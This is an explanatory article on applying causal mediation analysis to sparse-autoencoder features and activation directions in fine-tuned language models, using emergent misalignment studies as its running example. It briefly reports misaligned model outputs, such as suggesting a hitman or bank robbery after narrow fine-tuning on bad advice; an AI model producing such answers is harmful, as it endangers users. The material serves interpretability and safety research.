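# Mediation analysis with correlated mediators, applied to the internal features of language models

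## What it means for a feature to mediate a fine-tuning effect

Mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for working out how a cause brings about its effect. A researcher picks a variable that lies between a treatment and an outcome, called the mediator, and estimates how much of the treatment's effect passes through it. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of a nutrition course meant to improve heart health by changing what people eat. Diet is the mediator, and the indirect effect is the part of the course's effect on heart health that comes through diet. Health and social scientists developed most of these methods, and people who study the internals of language models now use them too.

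Suppose a developer fine-tunes an ordinary assistant model on several thousand medical questions with bad answers, such as advice to give three tablespoons of vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach. Afterwards the model gives bad medical advice, as expected, but it also becomes hostile on subjects unrelated to medicine. If a user complains about a husband, for example, it may suggest hiring a hitman. A researcher compares the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, finds that a feature associated with the speech of unpleasant characters is more active, and says that this "persona" feature mediates the change.

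Both answers are real examples reproduced in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The claim comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They described one "toxic persona" feature as "particularly effective in mediating emergent misalignment".

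The part of a fine-tuning effect that a feature mediates is the amount of the new behaviour that would be missing if fine-tuning had left that feature unchanged but done everything else it did. A rise in the feature during fine-tuning is not enough to show mediation, because fine-tuning changes many internal quantities at once and most of them may have no effect on the behaviour. It is also not enough to show that raising the feature by hand makes a polite model nasty, because the manual increase may be much larger than the one fine-tuning produced.

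### Activations, directions and latents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a concept a person would recognise often doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Researchers therefore often work with directions instead. A direction is a vector in the model's activation space, with one weight per neuron. The reading along a direction is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. If a direction represents hostility well, a high reading along it should go with hostile text.

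A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few parts from a very large set. Each part, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o and got 2.1 million latents. Latents come without labels, so they read the passages on which a latent was most active. For the tenth latent in their ranking, these were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it "toxic persona". Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as a correlational tool. Training an SAE identifies patterns that recur in the activations, but does not establish whether the model's behaviour depends on any of them.

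Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a further, usually small, set of examples. This changes the model's weights, so the same prompt then produces different activations and a different answer. The medical case is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples then behaves harmfully well outside that set. Betley and colleagues first observed this after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

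### The treatment, the mediator and the outcome

The treatment A is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. "Base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if, like GPT-4o, it had already been trained extensively as an assistant. The mediator M is a feature's value, such as that of the persona feature at the last token of the prompt. The outcome Y is a behaviour expressed as a number.

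A proportion mediated means little unless the outcome Y is stated with it, because a feature could easily carry a larger share of one outcome than of another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses two outcomes for the same models. The first is the share of misaligned answers when a model answers each of 168 prompts eight times. For a model fine-tuned on medical advice, this was 26.8%, or 360 of 1,344 answers. The second is how far fine-tuning shifted the model's relative log-likelihood towards the misaligned answer in fixed pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer. The medical model shifted by 0.290 on average over ten validation pairs. This second measure is smoother, but the answers in the pairs came from the medical model itself.

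For a given prompt, M(0) is the feature's reading in the base model and M(1) its reading in the fine-tuned model. Y(1, M(0)) is then the behaviour of the fine-tuned model when the feature has the value it takes in the base model, and the other combinations read the same way. With every term averaged over the prompts, the definitions are:

- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
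- Indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The last two lines sum to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) cancels. For the insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues, the total effect is 20 percentage points, which a mediation analysis would divide into the effect through a feature and the effect through everything else.

The full names, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect, go back to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2001. "Natural" means that the mediator takes whatever value it would have had anyway for that individual. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher instead fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. This effect has no indirect counterpart.

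### The mixed state

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the model has all its fine-tuned weights but the persona feature alone is set to the value it had on this prompt before fine-tuning. The later layers respond to that value as they would to any other.

No patient can be in the corresponding state. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself act on the disease. To isolate the drug's own effect, a doctor would have to give each patient the drug and exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug. The doctor could learn that amount only by observing the same patient untreated, which is rarely feasible. Schuler and colleagues use the standard term "cross-world" for such combinations, because the treatment comes from one possible history and the mediator from another. Every estimate of a natural effect in people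 therefore depends on inferring what would happen in a state that nobody has observed.

Researchers can measure Y(1, M(0)), the fine-tuned model's output with the feature set to its base-model value, by patching. They run a prompt through the base model, record the feature's value, then run the same prompt through the fine-tuned model and overwrite the feature with the recorded value. The resulting output is Y(1, M(0)) if the feature is the same thing in both models. In statistics, the "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe one unit under two different treatments. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), who brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, observed that this problem does not arise for a neural network, because researchers can rerun it on the same input under any intervention.

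The total effect can also be divided by raising the feature in the base model instead of lowering it in the fine-tuned model, and papers differ on which division they use. The indirect effect is then Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and the direct effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)). Pearl uses the name "indirect effect" for this version. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows another tradition, which calls it the "pure" indirect effect and uses the plain name for the version with A = 1. Schuler and colleagues relay advice to use the A = 1 version when asking whether a proposed mediator carries part of a known effect. That is the question about the persona feature, and the definitions above use the A = 1 version.

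### The linear case

If all the relationships are straight lines, two equations describe the whole situation:

M = m₀ + aA + error

Y = y₀ + c′A + bM + error

The coefficient a (the a-path, from treatment to mediator) is how far fine-tuning moves the feature. The coefficient b (the b-path, from mediator to outcome) is how much the behaviour changes per unit of the feature with the model held fixed. The indirect effect is therefore the product ab. The direct effect is c′, the total effect is c′ + ab, and the proportion mediated is ab divided by the total effect. The psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised this approach. It requires only ordinary regression, where each row of data is one prompt in one model.

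In an invented example, the persona feature averages 0.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the fine-tuned model, so a = 2. The base model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 21%, so the total effect is 20 percentage points. Within either model, the misalignment rate is 6 points higher on prompts where the feature is one unit higher, so b = 6. Then ab = 12 points, the direct effect is the remaining 8, and the proportion mediated is 12/20, or 60%. If this estimate is right, returning the feature to its base-model value in the fine-tuned model should lower misalignment from 21% to 9%, which is still above the base model's 1% because the direct effect remains.

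A feature mediates a fine-tuning effect only if fine-tuning changes the feature (path a) and the feature affects the answers (path b). If either a or b is zero, the feature mediates nothing. Fine-tuning can also act by lowering a feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data also suppresses features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. If such a feature normally makes bad answers less likely, a and b are both negative and their product is positive, as it is for a persona feature that rises and makes bad answers more likely.

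The product also shows why steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, does not measure the indirect effect. Wang and colleagues steered each latent as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. This is a sensible test of whether a latent can change the behaviour at all, but it can move the latent much further than fine-tuning did. In the invented example, steering the feature by 10 units would add 60 points of misalignment, five times the 12 points added when fine-tuning moved it by 2 units.

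Straight lines hide one complication. Suppose that the feature has more influence in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, 6 points per unit against 2. The four possible states then look like this:

| | Feature at its base value | Feature at its fine-tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 9% | 21% |

Lowering the feature in the fine-tuned model removes 12 points of the 20-point fine-tuning effect, while raising it in the base model adds only 4. The feature therefore mediates 60% of the effect by the first convention and 20% by the second, and both figures are correct. The 8-point difference is the interaction, the amount by which the feature's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he gets a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for him, the indirect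 effect is his entire recovery by the first convention and zero by the second.

The proportion mediated is unreliable when the total effect is close to zero or has the opposite sign to the indirect effect, as Schuler and colleagues mention. If the direct effect in the example were −10 instead of 8, the total effect would be 2 points and the proportion mediated would be 600%. The indirect effect of 12 points would still be meaningful, so it is safer to report the points first and the percentage second.

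### What the regression takes for granted

Patching produces the mixed state outright. A researcher who has only readings and behaviour scores must infer it, and for natural effects the inference is sound only under four assumptions about confounding, that is, about common causes:

1. Treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
2. Treatment and mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
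3. Mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
4. Mediator and outcome have no common cause, measured or unmeasured, that the treatment itself affects.

Fine-tuning experiments meet the two assumptions about the treatment by construction, because the researcher sets the value of A by loading one set of weights or the other, and runs the same prompts through both. In a study of patients, by contrast, sicker people may be more likely to get the drug. Even a randomised trial is not as good as using the same prompts, because its two groups resemble each other only on average.

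The construction does not show which part of the treatment matters. A = 1 stands for everything in one training run, including the wrong answers, their style and length, the number of steps and the random seed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call for placebo controls for this reason. In the medical case, the obvious placebo is a model fine-tuned on correct answers to similar questions. Wang and colleagues trained such models, which did not become misaligned, so the wrongness of the advice seems to matter.

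The two assumptions about the mediator are harder to justify, because nobody assigns the feature's value at random; it arises inside whichever model is running. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, a simulation study, notes that the assumption about mediator and outcome usually fails for this reason. With language models, the prompt is an obvious confounder. A question about revenge may raise the persona reading and also, separately, draw a nastier answer. Part of b then reflects the prompts rather than the feature. If 3 of the 6 points per unit in the example came from the prompts' subject matter, the true indirect effect would be 6 points, and the proportion mediated would be 30% instead of 60%. The researcher has the prompts, however, and can compare answers to similar ones.

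The last assumption is harder to satisfy, because fine-tuning rarely changes only one feature. The ten latents that most strongly steered misalignment in GPT-4o included several related to sarcasm as well as the toxic persona. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a sarcasm feature, which in turn raises the persona feature and also directly makes the answers worse. The sarcasm feature is then a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, and is itself affected by the treatment, so the natural effects through the persona feature alone cannot be recovered from the data without further assumptions. Schuler and colleagues warn that adding such a variable to the regression as if it were a background variable biases the estimate of the direct effect. Candidate features are usually correlated, so this situation is fairly typical.

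Besides the four conditions, the analysis requires positivity, which means that the data must contain the comparisons it relies on. If the persona feature never exceeds 1 in the base model and never falls below 2 in the fine-tuned one, the data contain no examples of a fine-tuned model with a low reading. The regression line will still give a value for Y(1, M(0)), but only by extrapolation.

Researchers who set the feature directly don't need the confounding assumptions about the mediator, because they determine its value and a hidden common cause can't affect it. This is the main reason to intervene on the model instead of fitting regressions to its readings.

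### Changing the prompt and changing the model

Most published mediation analyses of language models use a different treatment from the one described here, though the shared vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by editing the prompt. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The treatment was the edit, and the weights never changed. The mediators were neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simpler case. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome, and the researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second to see whether the answer shifts towards Paris.

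In a fine-tuning study, the prompt stays the same and the model changes. The formulas are the same as for a change of prompt, but the answers can be completely different. Suppose a feature is high on hostile prompts and low on friendly ones, to exactly the same degree before and after fine-tuning. It may mediate most of the difference between two prompts and none of the difference between the two models, because its a-path for fine-tuning is zero. Conversely, a feature that fine-tuning raised by the same amount on every prompt could account for a good part of the new behaviour, yet swapping prompts inside the fine-tuned model would never reveal it. Fine-tuning may also change the later layers that the feature feeds into, which a change of prompt does not. One unit of the feature can then have a larger effect in one model than in the other, which is how an interaction like the one in the table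 can arise.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also point out that a method applied only to the fine-tuned model can identify what drives its outputs but cannot show whether those drivers were there before fine-tuning. Their worked example, which uses hypothetical numbers, shows how the effects of fine-tuning and prompting can be confused. A medical assistant correctly tells users to seek urgent help 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises that to 90%, but adding a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. Anyone who compared only the original model with the fine-tuned, prompted one, and looked for the feature that mediates the fine-tuning effect, would be trying to explain a 65-point fall when fine-tuning had produced a 5-point rise.

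## Choosing the candidate features and measuring them

A mediation analysis starts from a table with one row for each prompt in each model. A row holds the reading of every candidate feature and a score for the answers. In an invented example with two fine-tuning runs, the rows for one prompt might look like this:

| Model | Prompt | Persona reading | Sarcasm reading | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
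| Base | "I feel bored" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 of 8 |
| Fine-tuned, run 1 | "I feel bored" | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Fine-tuned, run 2 | "I feel bored" | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1 of 8 |

To fill in the table, a researcher has to decide which features get a column and how to reduce each feature's many activations to one number. An SAE can have millions of latents, and testing each one requires generating and grading many answers, so the researcher first has to shorten the list without testing every latent this way.

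### Finding candidates

The usual method is to run the same prompts through both models and rank the latents by how much their average activation changed. This estimates path a for every latent at once. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models, kept 1,000, and steered with each. The size of the rise only weakly predicted how strongly a latent steered misalignment. The toxic persona latent, which had the strongest steering effect, had the tenth-largest rise, and the other nine latents on their final list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

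We would expect this from the product ab. A latent that rises by 3 units and adds 0.5 points of misalignment per unit accounts for 1.5 points. One that rises by 0.5 units and adds 10 points per unit accounts for 5 points, but it ranks lower by shift.

A large shift may also reflect the subject of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their base models on the first five tokens of random web texts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference in activations translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", even on these unrelated texts. A finance feature would therefore rank high even if it did not make the model hostile. The placebo control, here a model fine-tuned on good financial advice, should show the same shift, which helps rule out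 such candidates.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and sampled 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to the same prompts. For latent i at token t, the attribution is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((h − h̄) · d)

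Here d is the latent's direction, h is the activation at that token, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is the rate at which the answer becomes less likely as the activation changes. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. The ranking uses the score for the misaligned answer minus the score for the aligned one. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment up or down than the top 100 by activation difference.

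Attribution is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the effect levels off. It also uses only the fine-tuned model, so a latent can score high even if fine-tuning did not change it. Replacing h̄ with the base model's activation at the same token would fix the second problem and give a rough estimate of the indirect effect on the answer's log-probability.

Other methods start from a concept. To build a difference-of-means direction, a researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, then subtracts the second group's average activation from the first's. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built directions this way for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting and hiding an error. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, and each story had a counterpart on the other side with the same characters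 and situation.

A trained probe is a classifier, such as a logistic regression, that learns to predict which of the two groups a text belongs to from its activations. Its weights also form a direction. The classifier can use any difference between the groups, including incidental ones such as length or vocabulary. Matching the texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Both concept-based methods miss anything the researcher didn't think to look for.

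A feature may exist only after fine-tuning, so an SAE trained on the base model may have no latent for it. A crosscoder is an SAE variant trained on the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together, so each latent has a direction in each model. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* mentions that later work found methodological problems with crosscoders and proposed improvements.

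### The BLOCK-EM procedure

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) aimed to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising certain latents during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and read the activations using an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They selected the latents to penalise in three stages.

1. **Shift.** They ran 44 prompts through both models. For latent k, the shift is Δₖ = average over prompts of (z̄ₖ in the fine-tuned model − z̄ₖ in the base model), where z̄ₖ is the latent's activation averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. They kept the 250 latents with the largest rises and the 250 with the largest falls.
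2. **Induce and repair.** They steered each model with each latent at a fixed strength. In the base model they pushed the latent the way fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether misalignment rose. In the fine-tuned model they pushed it the opposite way, to see whether misalignment fell. A latent's score was the rise plus the fall, in percentage points. They kept the top 40 from each group, or up to 80 in all.
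3. **Calibration.** A fixed strength may be too weak for one latent and too strong for another. They therefore tried a range of strengths for each latent and found the strongest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They scored the latents again at those strengths and kept 20.

The quality limit is necessary because strong enough steering makes the model produce gibberish, which contains no misaligned answers and would look like a perfect repair. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also counted off-topic and absurd answers as incoherent. In their main experiments, they required each latent to both induce and repair misalignment to some degree, then ranked the latents by repair alone. They saw no meaningful difference between the two rankings.

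Requiring both effects is a good idea because induction alone shows only that the base model can be pushed into bad behaviour, perhaps by a route that fine-tuning never used. Repair shows that the fine-tuned model's behaviour is sensitive to the latent. The later stages were also worthwhile, since penalising the 20 latents that the full procedure selected prevented much more misalignment than penalising the 20 with the largest shifts.

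Like other steering results, however, the scores don't measure indirect effects. The 20 selected latents averaged 24 points each, for a total of 480 points, while the financial model gave misaligned answers only about 40% of the time on a separate set of prompts. The procedure produces a good list of candidates, but the researcher still has to estimate each one's share of the effect.

### Turning activations into readings

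How well a feature can be measured depends on the layer. Scherbakov and colleagues got the clearest readings of their concept directions at layer 23 of 36 in one model, 15 of 32 in another and 24 of 42 in a third. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's procedure worked much less well when they repeated it at the last layer, though the SAE they used there came from a slightly different version of the model. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best one, that choice is also a selection and needs testing on fresh prompts.

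The choice of tokens matters just as much. If a latent has an activation of 10 on one token of a 50-token prompt and zero on the rest, its average is 0.2, its maximum is 10, and its value at the last token is zero unless that is the active token. An average suits a feature that stays active through a passage, such as one for tone, while a maximum suits one that responds to a single word. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice for a feature that is supposed to shape the answer, because the model begins its answer from there.

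Rescaling a feature's readings doesn't change its indirect effect, *ab*. Multiplying them all by 10, for example, makes *a* ten times larger and *b* ten times smaller. Rescaling does affect a ranking of features by shift, so researchers often standardise readings by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They must use the same mean and standard deviation for both models. If they standardised each model separately, both would have an average of zero, and *a* would be zero.

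Some researchers use the cosine between the activation and the direction instead of the projection, as Scherbakov and colleagues did for most of their readings. The cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length, so if fine-tuning makes all activations longer, the projection may rise while the cosine stays the same.

A reading is comparable between models only if the direction means the same thing in both. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to later versions. They expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked that their SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations well after extended fine-tuning. Good reconstruction is some evidence that the SAE still applies, but it does not show that each latent still activates on the same text or has the same effect on the answer.

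A more direct check is to build the direction separately in each model from the same texts and compare the results. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for the pre-trained and assistant versions of three models, using several text formats. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The least similar pair of set-ups, plain stories in the pre-trained model and a detailed chat format in the assistant, still had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.92. Assistant training changes a model much more than fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers, so most directions probably stay fairly similar after narrow fine-tuning.

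### How many models the data describe

Running 10,000 prompts through one base model and one fine-tuned model produces 20,000 rows but only one comparison between models. We can use these rows to estimate how this fine-tuned model would behave on similar prompts, but not what another training run, with a different random seed or a different set of bad answers, would have produced.

With R training runs and P different prompts per run, the uncertainty in an average effect is roughly:

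(standard error)² = (variance between runs) / R + (variance between prompts) / (R × P)

Suppose the indirect effect has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs and 40 points between prompts. One run with 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Increasing this to 10,000 prompts lowers the standard error only to 6.0, while five runs with 400 prompts each lower it to 2.8. Treating the 2,000 prompts from a single run as independent evidence about this kind of fine-tuning would give a standard error of 0.9, which leaves out the variance between runs. The researcher can't estimate that variance from only one run.

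The number and kind of training runs needed depend on the claim. A claim about one released model requires only that model. A claim about fine-tuning on bad financial advice requires several seeds and preferably several datasets, and a claim about bad advice in general requires datasets on several subjects. Wang and colleagues ranked their latents over nine datasets and trained three seeds per dataset to measure misalignment, but used one seed per dataset when they related a sarcasm latent to satirical answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu drew their main list from one pair of models, then repeated the selection with a health-advice model and with two other base models.

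The list of candidates may be more stable than the size of their effects. Wang and colleagues found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant latents, but the persona latent's share of the effect could still vary between runs.

### Errors that enter with the measurements

Choosing candidates and testing them on the same prompts exaggerates their effects. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers to 40% of 44 prompts, with one answer each. That rate varies by about 7 points between sets of answers by chance alone. If a researcher steers with 80 latents that have no effect, the one with the best result will appear to lower misalignment by around 18 points. It helps to also require that candidates induce misalignment in the base model, because a model that is almost never misaligned rarely becomes so by chance.

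Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to find their latents and to test them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used those 44 prompts to select latents but evaluated the results on 29 others. At high penalty strengths, their method suppressed misalignment more on the 44 selection prompts than on the other 29. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contain different kinds of question. Still, only the result on the 29 prompts is a fair estimate of how well the method would work on new prompts.

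A worse error is to measure the feature on text that already contains the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. A toxic persona latent is likely to be active on such text whoever wrote it. If the researcher averages the latent's activation over the prompt and the answer, the average is high partly because the answer was bad. The outcome then affects the mediator, and a regression could give a large b even if the latent had no influence on the answer.

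Readings depend heavily on earlier text. In one model, Scherbakov and colleagues found that a token's reading at layer 22 correlated at 0.44 with the concept-related content of the words before it and at 0.14 with that of the words after it. Wang and colleagues' procedure for measuring shifts allows the measurement to include the answer. Including it does limited harm when the shifts are used to shortlist features that steering will test later, but the resulting shifts would be unsuitable for estimating b.

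Reading only the prompt's tokens avoids the problem, since the answer does not exist yet, but it misses any influence the feature gains while the model is writing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that this can matter, in a model that had become misaligned again after longer training. Restoring the base model's whole layer-20 activation at every token of the answer eliminated the misalignment, while restoring it only on the prompt had less effect.

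The remaining error is to leave out a feature that could plausibly explain part of the effect. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much they rose, so a feature that fine-tuning suppresses, such as one for the assistant's identity, could not become a candidate. Suppose that a weakened assistant feature accounts for 8 points of a 20-point effect, and that its reading tends to be low where the persona reading is high. If the table has no column for the assistant feature, the regression will attribute some of those 8 points to the persona feature. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this gap by keeping the latents that fell most as well as those that rose most.

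### Estimating a reading's reliability

Even a well-chosen direction contains noise, because the researcher estimates it from a limited number of texts. To find out how much, the researcher can split the texts randomly in half, estimate a direction from each half, and compare the two directions.

Scherbakov and colleagues did this at several sample sizes. They also measured how well each direction separated new stories, using the probability that a story expressing the concept gets a higher reading than one expressing its opposite. The ranges cover the medians for three models:

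| Stories per side | Separation of new stories | Cosine between two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A direction computed from eight stories per side already separates new stories well, but a second set of the same size gives a very different direction. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a direction is stable. Many directions can separate the same two groups of stories but give different readings on the prompts of a fine-tuning study.

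A simple model explains the numbers. Write the two estimates as v + e₁ and v + e₂, where v is the direction that unlimited stories would give and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to v and to each other. If S is the squared length of v and N that of each error, the cosine between the estimates is:

c = S / (S + N)

N is inversely proportional to the number of stories. At eight stories c is about 0.43, so N/S is about 1.33. At 128 stories, N/S should fall to 0.083 and c should rise to 0.92, which is what the researchers observed. At 500 stories the formula gives 0.98, slightly below the observed figure, probably because those halves kept each story with its matched opposite, which cancelled some of the noise.

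Each half contains only half the data, so c understates the reliability of the direction built from all of it. Combining the halves cuts N in half, so the reliability of the full direction is 2c / (1 + c), or 0.997 for c = 0.994.

A mediation analysis uses readings, so the researcher should also read the same prompts along both half-data directions and correlate the two sets of readings. This correlation, r, may be higher or lower than c, because errors in the directions affect r only where the prompts' activations vary. The same correction, 2r / (1 + r), gives the reliability of the readings from the combined direction. The researcher should calculate r within each model, because pooling the two models would let the large gap between their averages hide disagreements about individual prompts. Unreliable readings distort estimates most when several correlated features are in the same regression.

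Comparing directions computed from random halves of the texts reveals only the noise that differs between the halves. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from stories by two different language models, again with 500 stories per side, the cosine fell from above 0.99 to about 0.87 because each model's writing habits had become part of the direction. Splitting the texts by writer, genre or language is therefore a stricter test than splitting them at random.

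Two different concepts can also have directions more similar than these. In one of the models, the directions for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was still more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so the two were distinguishable, but a high reading along one direction may come from the other concept.

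## Testing whether two features are independent variables

Suppose fine-tuning raised both the persona reading and the sarcasm reading, and a researcher wants to know how many points of misalignment each one mediates. The question has an answer only if the two readings measure different features. If both are noisy measurements of one feature, a regression will still divide the effect between them, but arbitrarily.

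Papers often address this by reporting that two features are "independent". The word has three meanings in this literature:

1. The features are uncorrelated. With the model and the prompt held fixed, a high reading on one does not tend to go with a high or a low reading on the other.
2. The directions are perpendicular, so the cosine between them is zero.
3. The features are separately adjustable. A researcher can change either one while the other stays where it was, and the change has the same effect on the answers whatever the other's value.

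Two mediators can be correlated and still be separate variables, as height and weight are. Correlation makes each mediator's share of the effect harder to estimate, but it does not make that share meaningless. The problem is more serious if nobody can change the two features separately, because the indirect effect through one feature is defined by changing that feature alone.

### Correlation with the model and prompt held fixed

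Differences between models can create a correlation between unrelated features. Suppose two readings are uncorrelated within each model, each with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning raises both by 2 units. In a table with equal numbers of base and fine-tuned rows, their correlation is 0.5. Differences between prompts can also create a correlation, for example if hostile prompts raise both readings.

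The researcher removes both influences by subtracting the model's average and the prompt's average from each reading, then adding back the overall average. With one base model and one fine-tuned model, the remaining correlation shows whether fine-tuning raised sarcasm most on the same prompts where it raised persona most. There is no other source of variation, because the model and the prompt completely determine a reading at the prompt's last token. With several fine-tuning runs, the researcher can also compare runs on the same prompt to see whether those that raised one feature more also raised the other more.

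Noise in the readings usually makes two features look less correlated than they are. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. If two readings correlate at 0.80 and each has a reliability of 0.82, the corrected correlation is 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, and the two readings probably measure the same thing. The correction assumes that the errors in the two readings are unrelated, which may be false if the researcher built both directions from the same texts.

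### The geometry of two readings

Let h be the list of activations at one token, and let v₁ and v₂ be two directions of length 1. The readings are v₁·h and v₂·h, and the cosine between the directions is c = v₁·v₂. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, a table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons everywhere else. Then:

covariance of the two readings = v₁′Σv₂

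The cosine depends only on the directions, while the covariance also depends on Σ, which can change with the model and the prompts. The two measures always agree about independence only if every neuron has the same variance and no two neurons covary, because v₁′Σv₂ is then a multiple of c. Language models don't meet this condition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that the models' activations vary unevenly and that some directions are more closely coupled than others.

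Two examples show how far apart the measures can be. Both use a model with only two neurons, each with a variance of 1.

In the first, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), so the directions are perpendicular and each reads one neuron. If the neurons have a covariance of 0.8, the readings have a correlation of 0.8.

In the second example, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 0.6. If the neurons have a covariance of −0.75, the covariance of the readings is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. The positive contribution from the overlap between the directions exactly cancels the negative contribution from the covariance between the neurons.

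### Changing one reading at a time

Steering by one unit along v₁ replaces h with h + v₁. The second reading then changes by v₂·v₁, which is the cosine c. The covariance matrix does not come into it:

| | Perpendicular, correlated pair | Overlapping, uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between the readings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in the second reading after steering one unit along v₁ | 0 | 0.6 |

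Someone with only the readings would predict the opposite in both columns. In the first pair, the second feature's reading is normally 0.8 units higher when the first's is one unit higher, but steering the first feature does not change the second's reading.

To move the first reading alone when the directions overlap, the researcher needs a vector w that satisfies v₁·w = 1 and v₂·w = 0. Try w = pv₁ + qv₂. The two conditions become p + qc = 1 and pc + q = 0. The second gives q = −pc, and substituting this into the first gives p = 1/(1 − c²). Therefore:

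w = (v₁ − cv₂) / (1 − c²)

For the overlapping pair, w = (1, −0.75). Adding w raises the first reading by 1 and changes the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

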